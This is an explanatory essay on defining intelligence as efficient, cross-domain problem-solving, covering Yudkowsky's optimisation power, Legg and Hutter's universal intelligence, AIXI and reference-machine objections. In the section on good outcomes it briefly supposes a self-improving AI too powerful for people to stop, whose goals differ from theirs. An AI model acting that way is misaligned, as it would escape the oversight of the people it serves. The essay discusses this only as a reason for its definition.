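# Intelligence as efficient problem-solving: the definitions, and the place of learning and memory in them

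## The definition and the terms it needs

Many researchers in artificial intelligence define intelligence as the ability to bring about good outcomes across a range of problems while using few resources. The word has no standard definition, and psychologists, dictionary-makers and computer scientists have produced dozens. This one applies equally to a person, a rat or a program, because it concerns what a system achieves and the resources it uses, not brains, language or consciousness. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Optimisation power is roughly how well a system can shape the world to its preferences.

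An outcome is good, in this sense, if it serves the goal better than the alternatives do. The goal can be anything, so a burglar who opens a safe has solved the same problem as an owner who opens it after forgetting the code.

The range of problems matters because success at a single narrow task is weak evidence of intelligence. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the 1976 text of their lecture, AI founders Allen Newell and Herbert Simon pointed out that the designer of a system for a narrow task can foresee every variation in it, so the need for intelligence is not apparent. Efficiency matters too. MIRI compares two agents that are equally able to get what they want, one of which needs far more resources. The one that needs fewer seems more intelligent. The place of learning and memory in the definition is less obvious, and much of the disagreement about the definition concerns them.

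### A lock with 10,000 codes

A combination lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10,000 possible codes, one of which opens it. Each code entered counts as one try. In the simplest case, every code is equally likely to be the right one, and the lock only opens or stays shut.

The *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, here whatever works the dials. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, here the lock, and it returns an observation after each try (open or still shut). In some theories the environment also returns a reward, a number that is higher when things go better. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use rewards because a tester cannot assume a machine will understand instructions. People who test animals have the same problem and use food. Legg and Hutter also hold that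 an agent's intelligence is of interest only if the agent has a goal, because nobody could observe its intelligence otherwise.

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, given what has happened so far. Starting at 0000 and counting upwards is a policy, and so is trying birthdays first. Spinning the dials at random without keeping track of past tries is also a policy, but a poor one, because the agent will sometimes repeat a code that has failed.

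The *problem space* consists of the possible states, the moves between them, and the states that count as solutions. For the lock, these are the 10,000 settings, the turns of a dial that change one setting to another, and the single setting that opens it. The term comes from Newell and Simon, who hold that someone has a problem when they can test whether something is a solution but have no immediate way to produce one. A chess player, for example, can recognise checkmate but still has to find a way to reach it.

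A *resource* is anything used up in solving a problem, such as time, computation, energy, data or actions. The lock example measures only tries, so a person and a robot who both need 40 tries count as equally efficient, even if the robot drained a battery.

The plain lock is an awkward test of intelligence because the only clever thing an agent can do is avoid repeating failed codes. Newell and Simon argued that if solutions lie at random in the problem space, so that no information could make any search better than a random one, then no system can show more intelligence than another, though one may have better luck. An agent can show intelligence only if the space contains some pattern, the agent can detect it, and detecting it changes what the agent tries next.

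Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) had already illustrated the point with a much bigger lock, a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A blind search would try about 50 billion billion combinations on average before finding the right one. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct number, the safe-cracker can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 tries. The problem space is still the same size, and a safe-cracker who ignored the clicks would be back to the blind search.

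### Capacity, performance and skill

Suppose a woman opens the four-dial lock on her first try. She may have been lucky, had the code on a slip of paper, or worked it out from the owner's date of birth, which she had seen on an envelope. Her performance on that one occasion is the same in each case.

Skill is how well a system performs a given task, regardless of how it came to do so. The slip of paper gives her perfect skill at this lock and none at the lock next door. The capacity to solve problems is broader than skill because it concerns what a system would do over many problems, including some nobody has set it yet. An observer can therefore only infer it from performances.

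Psychological tests have the same difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe most standard intelligence tests as static, meaning that they sample what a person knows and how well the person does on one-off problems. Someone with a great capacity to learn but very little schooling may do badly on them. A dynamic test would measure that capacity more directly, because the tester sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt, and watches how the person adapts. Such tests cost more because the tester has to be there throughout, and they leave more room for the tester's bias. Legg and Hutter expected that automating the tester could avoid both problems when testing machines.

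They also ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but knows little and makes mistakes an adult would avoid, is as intelligent as an adult. Their answer depends on how much time the agent has. They argue that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience, while dealing with it in the very long run may need hardly any intelligence, since trying a vast number of possibilities could be enough. That leaves how quickly the agent can learn and adapt under the constraints of the problem. This answer is reasonable, but it makes speed of learning central to intelligence, and their one-line definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", mentions neither speed nor learning.

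### From Binet to a catalogue of 71 definitions

Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, defined intelligence as judgement, or good sense, including the ability to adapt to circumstances. His test, designed for children with learning problems, had 30 short tasks close to everyday life, such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits. The American psychologist David Wechsler thought that tests of this kind relied too heavily on words and so penalised deaf people and anyone who had grown up with another language, so he added non-verbal tasks. He defined intelligence as a global capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. Both definitions include success and breadth, but neither includes efficiency.

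The resources used to solve a problem became a prominent concern with computers, which can search through every possibility in principle but run out of time in practice. Newell and Simon measured a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve stated ends despite variations and difficulties in its tasks. They added that intelligence consists largely in choosing well what to do next, because real systems have scarce processing resources. In their view, a task is a problem because of the amount of search it would require of a system that applied too little intelligence to it. They did not take a large search as a sign of intelligence.

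Two later, shorter definitions emphasize efficiency. In 1991, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in a search space that looks immense beforehand. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined it as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals.

All of these appear among the 71 definitions in Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which took 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky dismissed the first two groups as black boxes with human parts inside. The complaint is fair to some of them. One entry, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, which leaves abstract thinking undefined.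 Among the AI researchers' definitions, he picked out Kurzweil's, Lenat and Feigenbaum's, and Legg and Hutter's own as close to his formula, "efficient cross-domain optimization". But Legg and Hutter's leaves out the resources used, and the other two leave out the range of problems.

A count of the wording shows how unevenly the parts turn up across the catalogue.

| Entries that mention | Collective sources (18) | Psychologists (35) | AI researchers (18) | All (71) |
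|---|---|---|---|---|
| a goal, by that word | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| learning, by that word | 12 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| memory or storage | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| speed, economy or limited resources | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| efficiency, by that word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting words is crude. It misses Roger Schank's "getting better over time", which is surely about learning, and two of the entries under speed concern only how quickly a person learns. The catalogue also contains only the definitions its compilers had come across, so it is not a survey of opinion. Even so, the groups differ greatly, with dictionaries explaining intelligence by learning and AI researchers explaining it by goals.

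Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in the whole collection of definitions: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They built their one-line definition from these features and, elsewhere, a formula. Efficient use of resources is not one of the three. Some respected researchers, most of them in AI, do make it part of the meaning of intelligence, but the definitions as a whole don't converge on it.

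### Where to put learning and memory

Some psychologists have defined intelligence in terms of learning. W. F. Dearborn equated it with the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and H. Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". Lloyd Humphreys also included memory in his definition, describing intelligence as the result of acquiring information and skills, storing them, retrieving them and using them in new contexts.

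Legg and Hutter treat learning as a means to success in many environments, along with reasoning and planning. Intelligence is the effect of such capacities, and a machine might achieve the same effect through capacities that humans lack. On this view, an agent gets no separate credit for learning, because any benefit from learning already appears in its results. The same reasoning would apply to memory, which no AI researcher's definition in the catalogue mentions. The definitions may omit it partly because memory tasks, once a hallmark of human intelligence, are trivial for a computer, as Legg and Hutter remark.

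Learning and memory also use resources. An agent may spend a week practising on a lock, and a store of old codes takes up space and takes time to search.

The choice affects which agents count as intelligent. Suppose an agent opens the four-dial lock after a long search and writes down the code. The next day it needs one try. Its efficiency, measured in tries per opening, has improved enormously, but few people would say its intelligence has. But some stored knowledge may count. Newell and Simon reported that much of a chess master's skill comes from recognising on the order of 50,000 familiar board patterns and knowing actions that suit each one. They proposed stores of this kind as a way to make problem-solving systems more intelligent. The difference seems to be that the written code works on one lock, while the chess patterns help in games that nobody has played before. One could therefore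 credit memory in proportion to how much it helps with problems other than the one that produced it. The one-sentence definition doesn't include that rule, but is compatible with it.

### What such a definition is for

Most of these definitions are closer to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called *explication*, the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one, than to a record of how people use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, sets out his four standards for judging a replacement. It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve the uses that matter, exact, fruitful (useful in stating laws and in connecting with theories that already work), and as simple as the other three allow. Similarity can give way to the other standards. Biologists, for example, stopped classing whales as fish, against common usage,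 because the new classification served their research better. All four standards are matters of degree, and no explication is the correct one; several can coexist for different purposes.

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, used a close variant of these standards to argue that intelligence means adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen (2026) used Carnap's four standards to compare six definitions of intelligence.

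Defining intelligence as efficient problem-solving is simple. It also seems fruitful, because it allows comparisons between very different systems, which a scale built around human beings does not. Yudkowsky illustrates the limits of such a scale with a "Fly-Q" test for aeroplanes, standardised on the average pigeon, which would have been little use to the Wright brothers. The definition less clearly meets the similarity criterion, as the example of the agent with the written-down code suggests.

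The definition is inexact, as MIRI acknowledges, but MIRI argues that a field can make progress with a loose definition, as the builders of self-driving cars did. In 1995 a car named Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip. Nobody had to decide whether that made it a self-driving car, because engineers could measure accident rates and time without human help, and see those figures improve. This argument is convincing when the question is whether systems are improving, but less so when someone wants to rank two systems and one needs fewer tries while the other uses less energy.

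The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to explication in general. He argued that replacing a vague concept with an exact one changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Someone who asks whether a machine understands anything, and is given a figure for its results per unit of resource, has some reason to agree. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear when that vagueness is removed. His own work on evidence provides an example. "This evidence confirms the theory" can mean that the evidence makes the theory likely, or only that it makes the theory more likely than before. Confusing the two meanings had led to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other.

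"Intelligent" may similarly cover two concepts, how well an agent solves problems now and how readily it becomes able to solve new ones. The AI researcher François Chollet chose the second when he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If the word covers both, the adult can be ahead of the child in the first sense and behind in the second, and which of them is more intelligent depends on the purpose of asking.

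## What counts as a good outcome, and how success is scored

A good outcome may be one the agent wanted, one the agent's tester scores highly, or one that is morally good. Definitions of intelligence as problem-solving use the agent's preferences or the tester's score, and leave out morality.

There is a reason not to require good aims in a definition of intelligence. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky warns that some possible minds will steer the future into regions that are not good. Muehlhauser and Helm begin a paper on machine ethics by warning that a self-improving AI might become too powerful for people to stop, which could be disastrous if its goals differed from theirs. If the definition required good aims, such an AI would count as unintelligent even though it would be just as dangerous.

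What an agent prefers can also differ from what the tester rewards. Suppose a tester rewards an agent for opening the four-dial lock, but the agent prefers the lock shut. The agent leaves it shut, so it gets what it wants but no reward. Legg and Hutter score agents by reward, whereas Yudkowsky scores them by their own preferences. Yudkowsky's measure suits someone worried about an AI with bad aims, because such an AI could be useless at what its owners ask for but very good at getting what it wants.

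### Measuring success in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures success by how rare an equally good outcome would be if chance alone decided. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes. This gives the chance that a random pick would do at least as well.
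4. Take the base-2 logarithm of the inverse, which gives a figure in bits.

If there are N possible outcomes, and n of them are at least as good as the one achieved, optimisation power is log2(N/n).

For an agent that wants the lock open, only one of the 10,000 settings works, so success scores log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. Leaving it shut scores zero, because every setting gives a result at least that good. For an agent that wants the lock shut, 9,999 settings work, so success scores about 0.0001 bits.

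Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the raw fractions become tiny. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let the scores for independent problems be added together. An agent that opens two such locks has found the one pair of settings, out of 100 million, that opens both, which scores 26.6 bits. When outcomes are continuous, a weighting replaces the count. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal that practical methods can approximate.

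The score for the lock is 13.3 bits whether the agent needed one try or 9,000. A reader of *Optimization* objected that a measure that ignores time and number of tries will usually rank exhaustive search as the best method. Stuart Armstrong answered a similar objection in the discussion of his *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) by pointing to deadlines. If an AI has a year before someone destroys it, and spends the year on a search that never finishes, it achieves nothing and scores zero. Similarly, an agent that takes five seconds per code needs almost 14 hours to try every code on the lock, so if a guard returns after an hour, the agent has had only a 7.2% chance of opening it.

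This answers part of the objection. But an agent that opens the lock in the first minute meets the deadline just as well as one that opens it in the last, so a measure of efficiency has to account separately for the resources used, as MIRI's definition does by dividing by them.

### Why average utility will not do

A more familiar approach would score an agent by the average utility of the outcomes it achieves. A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that an agent choosing between gambles always takes the one with the higher average utility. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives the example that adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change what the agent would choose.

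Average utility can be used to compare one agent's performance on different days, as long as its utility function stays the same. It can't be used to compare agents with different utility functions, because the scale of each function is arbitrary. If an agent gives an open lock a utility of 1 and a shut lock 0, and opens half the locks it meets, its average is 0.5. Replacing the 1 with 1,000 raises the average to 500, although the agent behaves exactly as before. Neither average shows whether it is doing better than an agent that bakes bread and averages 20. Optimisation power avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the outcomes, which rescaling doesn't change.

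### Working out what an agent wants

Scoring an agent by its own preferences is difficult because an observer has to guess them from what the agent does. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out, in reply to *Optimization*, that any behaviour could count as success if the observer may suppose any preferences at all. For example, one could claim that a lottery preferred the numbers 6, 39, 45, 46, 48 and 36 to win. Yudkowsky's remedy is to treat such overcomplicated preferences as very improbable from the start, and simpler ones as more probable.

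He also proposes deciding whether to attribute goals to a system by checking whether doing so shortens the description of events. If one observer sends another a record of what happened, stating what an agent wants and how capable it is takes up part of the message but lets the receiver work out much of the rest. Suppose an agent visits ten doors, each with its own four-dial lock, and both observers know the codes. Listing the final dial settings takes 133 bits. If "it wants the doors open and can open them" takes 40 bits, stating the goal instead saves 93. For a single door, the settings take only 13.3 bits, so stating the goal would make the message longer.

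A description of a system in terms of goals must also be more useful for prediction than any description without them. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to doesn't help predict the next flip. A goal does help with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because an opponent could predict its win much more easily than its moves. By contrast, an observer of a billiard table normally has to follow every collision to know where the balls will end up. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Belief in intelligence* drew a similar contrast between Kasparov and a pinball machine. Anyone who knows the probability of each bounce can prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but the probabilities of Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to predict his result.

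Whether a system counts as goal-directed therefore depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts this, and adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people the way we predict machines, without referring to their goals. This dependence on the observer is fine for deciding how to make predictions, but less satisfactory for anyone who wants intelligence to be a property of the agent alone.

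Sometimes an observer can detect optimisation without knowing the final goal. Someone who found alien cables made of a flexible, high-temperature superconductor could tell that they carried electricity very well without knowing what the electricity was for. In other cases there may be no consistent goal. One gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, so there is no ranking from which to calculate a score. But switching between options doesn't prove inconsistency. One reader observed that a prisoner offered food, water or a book every few hours will sensibly vary the choice.

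More recently, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the inference formal by adapting a method from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour. Its measure applies to a known utility function or a set of candidate utility functions, and the paper includes algorithms for computing it and preliminary experiments.

### How the choice of outcomes affects the score

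If someone lists only two outcomes for the lock, open and shut, then opening it scores 1 bit instead of 13.3. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, avoids this by replacing the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Optimisation power is then the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the default probability of doing at least as well. If the default is to enter one random code, opening the lock scores 13.3 bits however finely the outcomes are divided.

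Someone still has to choose the default. If the default is to leave the lock alone, the lock has no chance of opening, and the score is infinite.

The score also depends on the range of possible outcomes. Armstrong, developing a point by Tim Tyler, a persistent critic of the measure, described an agent that has to print the smallest whole number it can and prints 0. If the printer can produce any number of up to ten digits, and all are equally likely by default, the agent scores 33.2 bits. With a 20-digit printer it scores 66.4 bits, although the task is just as easy. If the goal is instead to name the largest possible number, with no upper limit, the agent scores zero, because almost all the alternatives are better than any answer it gives.

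An agent's situation can also affect its score more than its abilities do. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous, abandoned bank account. He can now achieve things that Einstein could not, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Conversely, an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads can score at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a vast structure in space to make sure.

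Someone who opens a lock with one lucky guess scores 13.3 bits, the same as a safe-cracker who never fails. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* corrects for luck by averaging the score over all the outcomes an action might produce. The guesser opens the lock once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise scores zero, which averages about 0.0013 bits. An observer can't tell from a single success how likely it was, so they need more trials and have to average the results. If they added the results instead, a machine that solved the same puzzle twice would get double the score without being any better at it.

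### Toby Ord's two strings

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared two tasks that each require an agent to output ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. In the second, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the first requirement, one starting with 0 and the other with 1, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings encode a pleasant song, so success at the second task scores fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code can produce the alternating string, while writing a song seems to take much more intelligence.

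Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people see the short program at once and don't notice the mental work of finding it. An agent that could only submit random strings, and learn whether each one passed, would find the alternating string harder. He thought that how impressive a solution seems to people is more complicated, because it depends on how people search, and that an account of it should build on optimisation power.

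He is right about blind search. But as another reader noted, the comparison changes if the tester reports how close each string comes. The agent can then alter the alternating string bit by bit and keep whatever helps, which makes that string the easier task again. Optimisation power measures how hard a task is for a searcher with no intelligence. It is a useful baseline but a poor measure of how much intelligence a successful agent needed.

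In the discussion of Armstrong's post, two problems of very different difficulty each score about 20 bits. One is subtracting one number from another, where the answer could be any of about a million numbers. The other is finding the only combination of 20 yes-or-no values that makes a logical formula true. Subtraction stays easy as the numbers grow, but nobody knows a method that solves every large formula quickly. By this score, a pocket calculator would match a machine that could solve all such formulas quickly, even though that machine would be an extraordinary invention.

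Yudkowsky gets around this by asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that searches the space well. He concedes that there is no absolute answer, because natural selection would take many small steps down a smooth slope that a human engineer could cross in one. Testing an agent on a range of problems also helps, since a program that prints alternating bits will fail at almost everything else.

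### Rare outcomes and valuable ones

Armstrong had two objections of his own. The first was that the definition is not fully rigorous, because it is unclear what a "random try" is. Later in 2012 he explained why this is hard to fix. The baseline is supposed to be the world without the agent, but a complete description of any outcome includes whether the agent exists. So one has to match worlds that contain the agent with worlds that don't, and decide which differences to ignore.

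His second objection was that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only slightly better, and he saw no reason to fear such an AI. Other commenters replied that the size of the improvement depends on the problem. If half of all plans already have a 99% chance of success, another 100 bits of optimisation cannot achieve much. They are right, but estimating how much difference an AI could make still requires knowing the value of what it finds as well as its rarity.

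A ranking can also be inadequate when outcomes are uncertain. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) compares an agent that gets its best outcome half the time and its third-best otherwise with one that gets its second-best 99% of the time and its fourth-best otherwise. Which agent does better depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, and a ranking doesn't include that information.

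Averaging the bits can rank agents wrongly, giving a higher score to one with lower expected utility. For example, suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An agent that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while an agent that gets the best and the worst half the time each has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

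*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that takes account of these gaps without depending on an arbitrary scale. One attempt measures utility upwards from the worst outcome, and asks what fraction of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling doesn't affect this, but the choice of worst outcome does, even if that outcome could never happen. For the lock, all the utility comes from opening it, so the fraction is 1 and success scores zero bits. If someone adds an explosion with zero probability and an enormous negative utility, the score rises towards 13.3 bits. (The post itself warns of a distortion in the other direction, towards zero.)

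Another version, by John Wentworth, converts utilities into probabilities, so that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the average length of a coded message. But an action's extra bits equal its extra utility, so doubling every utility doubles the bits, and the measure still depends on an arbitrary scale.

Three months later, the same authors listed six formal requirements. A measure should:

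- change smoothly as probabilities and utilities change
- stay the same if every utility is multiplied by a positive number
- stay the same if a constant is added to every utility
- be zero when expected utility is no different from the default
- be higher whenever expected utility is higher
- score a gamble between two actions at the weighted average of their scores.

They proved that any measure meeting all six requirements is just expected utility on some chosen scale, with the default set to zero. On one such scale, a safe-cracker who never fails scores 0.9999 for a four-dial lock and 0.99 for a two-dial lock, so the scores barely reflect the difference in difficulty. The proof allows for a more interesting choice of scale, but they took it as fairly strong evidence that one of the requirements must be dropped. Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, already fails three of them: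 smoothness, the zero point, and higher scores for higher expected utility.

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the requirement about gambles. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would make expected utility at least as high as the agent made it. An agent therefore gets no credit for changing the world more than its goal required. Size is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a random code as the default, an agent that opens the lock 99% of the time scores about 6.6 bits. An agent that never fails scores infinity, because ruling out something that was possible by default counts here as an infinitely large change.

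## Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess had been changed slightly, Kasparov would still have played well, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers had extensively reworked it. A designer can prepare an agent for a single task in advance, so a score on that task does not measure this difference.

Legg and Hutter therefore score an agent on every task that a computer could set. Their measure, *universal intelligence*, is a weighted sum:

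Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits. The sum runs over all computable environments whose rewards can never total more than 1.

### Reward, range and weight

Total reward depends on how long the test runs. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle of action and response. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in each cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails 900 to 936.

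The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per cycle. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is 100 cycles away is worth about 0.004, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this because, whatever the factor, some tasks need a longer horizon, and because the factor would be another arbitrary choice. They instead cap the total reward at 1, so how much early success matters depends on the environment.

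An environment is computable if a program could simulate it. It can involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. A wider range would include environments with no finite description, most of which have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter argue that nothing in known physics is uncomputable.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A more elaborate formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, gives the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. If simple environments have more weight, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average.

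The measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can. Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to specify a *reference machine*, an idealised computer with its own language that can run any program. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves that environment's weight, because a bit has two possible values.

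An environment can be complex in this sense without being difficult. It can have thousands of interlocking rules and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, an agent has two buttons, and only the right one gives a reward. In the second, which Legg and Hutter describe, an action gives a reward only if it differs from the previous one. In both, the available reward halves with each cycle, so the total can't exceed 1. The third is a game of chess with a reward of 1 for a win. The complexities below are invented, and a real chess program would be far longer than 10 bits.

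The specialist plays perfect chess and nothing else. The generalist knows nothing in advance but learns from its rewards. It loses half the reward by pressing the wrong button first. It loses three quarters by taking two cycles to discover the alternating pattern, and it never wins at chess.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
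| Alternation | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.141 |

The generalist scores 144 times as much as the specialist. With equal weights, the specialist would score higher, averaging 0.33 to the generalist's 0.25. So the result depends on the weights as well as on the number of environments in which each agent succeeds.

### Learning and memory without their names

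The formula has no separate term for learning or memory, but it allows for both because the policy can depend on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards.

An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must use its history to score well across many environments. Suppose a second two-button box looks the same as the first but rewards the left button. An agent that ignores its history behaves the same way in both boxes, so each press that is rewarded in one box goes unrewarded in the other, and its average score is 0.5. An agent that remembers whether its first press was rewarded can switch buttons if it wasn't. It scores 1 in one box and 0.5 in the other, for an average of 0.75.

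Legg and Hutter compare some simple agents in this way. One keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation, and usually takes the action with the best record. It can't master the alternating task, because it doesn't relate its present action to its previous one. An agent that records the last two cycles can master it, and in general scores higher. A third agent also looks two rewards ahead. It will climb a playground slide for no immediate reward, because sliding down brings more reward than resting at the bottom.

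The agent starts each environment with an empty history, so what it learns in one doesn't carry over to the next. Knowledge that is useful everywhere has to be part of the policy from the start. The measure rewards learning within a task, but not accumulating knowledge over a lifetime of different tasks, unless one treats the whole lifetime as a single environment.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

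The policy that maximises universal intelligence is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. Before each action, AIXI would do the following:

1. Start with every computable environment, each with its weight of 2^(−K(μ)).
2. Adjust the weights according to how well each environment predicts the history so far.
3. Work out the expected future reward of each possible action, averaged over the environments by weight and assuming the best choices afterwards.
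4. Take the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer could run this procedure, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every case. AIXI is useful mainly as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the transition from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, treats AIXI as the endpoint of a continuous scale of intelligence, so it can describe both stages without giving either an exact threshold. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) fits universal intelligence into a broader theory, which defines intelligence as the ability to generate new instances of a concept. For universal intelligence, the concept is behaviour that earns the most reward in an environment.

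AIXI's top score is not independent evidence for the measure. Hutter had designed an earlier ranking of agents to match AIXI's equations, and he and Legg derived universal intelligence from that ranking. AIXI also begins with the same weights that the measure uses.

### A score nobody can calculate

The obstacle that rules out building AIXI also rules out calculating anyone's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people check for many. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those particular checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

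This is a good defence of the measure as a definition, but it doesn't show how to compare two real systems. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls the measure practically uncomputable. To get a score it can use in calculations about energy, it replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. Someone then has to choose the tasks and their weights, which is what Legg and Hutter were trying to avoid.

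### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter had not entirely avoided such choices either, because an environment's complexity depends on the reference machine. Any such machine can run another's programs if it is first given a translator, so switching machines changes every environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, though that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

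In the three-environment example, suppose a new machine treats the single digit 0 as the complete program for chess. Every other program is its old code with a 1 in front. Chess now has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of 1/2, while the programs for the other two environments each become one bit longer. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.07, although neither agent has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem can be arbitrarily severe. Their main construction starts with any computable policy, however foolish, and adds an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight.

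An AIXI built on that machine will follow the foolish policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because while it obeys, it sees what it would see if the punishment didn't exist. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than random guessing.

AIXI can score close to the measure's minimum if the tester uses a different machine from the one AIXI was built on. And for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, the tester can choose a machine that brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hutter, one of the measure's two creators, concluded with Leike that the measure is "entirely subjective".

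One reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly capable agents, and that natural choices of machine would leave their simple agents in much the same order. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable set of probabilities over machines based on how easily each simulates the others, but no such set exists.

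Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. That limits the bias, but someone still has to choose the standard. A short translator in only one direction offers little protection, because if the threshold for disobedience is a reward of 0.001, the rigged machine can run any ordinary program with only 10 extra bits.

So a universal intelligence score means little unless the reference machine is stated. The measure can still be useful if agents rank in roughly the same order across a range of sensible machines, but this has to be tested.

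The preference for simplicity has critics even when the machine is sensible. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions over a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. Some concentration is unavoidable, because any set of weights with a finite total must put most of that total on a finite number of environments. But the objection does show that "a wide range" means less than it seems to, since an agent could do very badly in nearly every environment in the sum and still score well.

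### No free lunch

A different argument is that no agent can be better than others in general. The "no free lunch" theorems, associated with the mathematician David Wolpert, show that if all possible problems count equally, every search method does equally well on average. For example, if every continuation of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is equally likely, then 10 is no better a guess than 58 or 3, and studying the first four numbers does not help.

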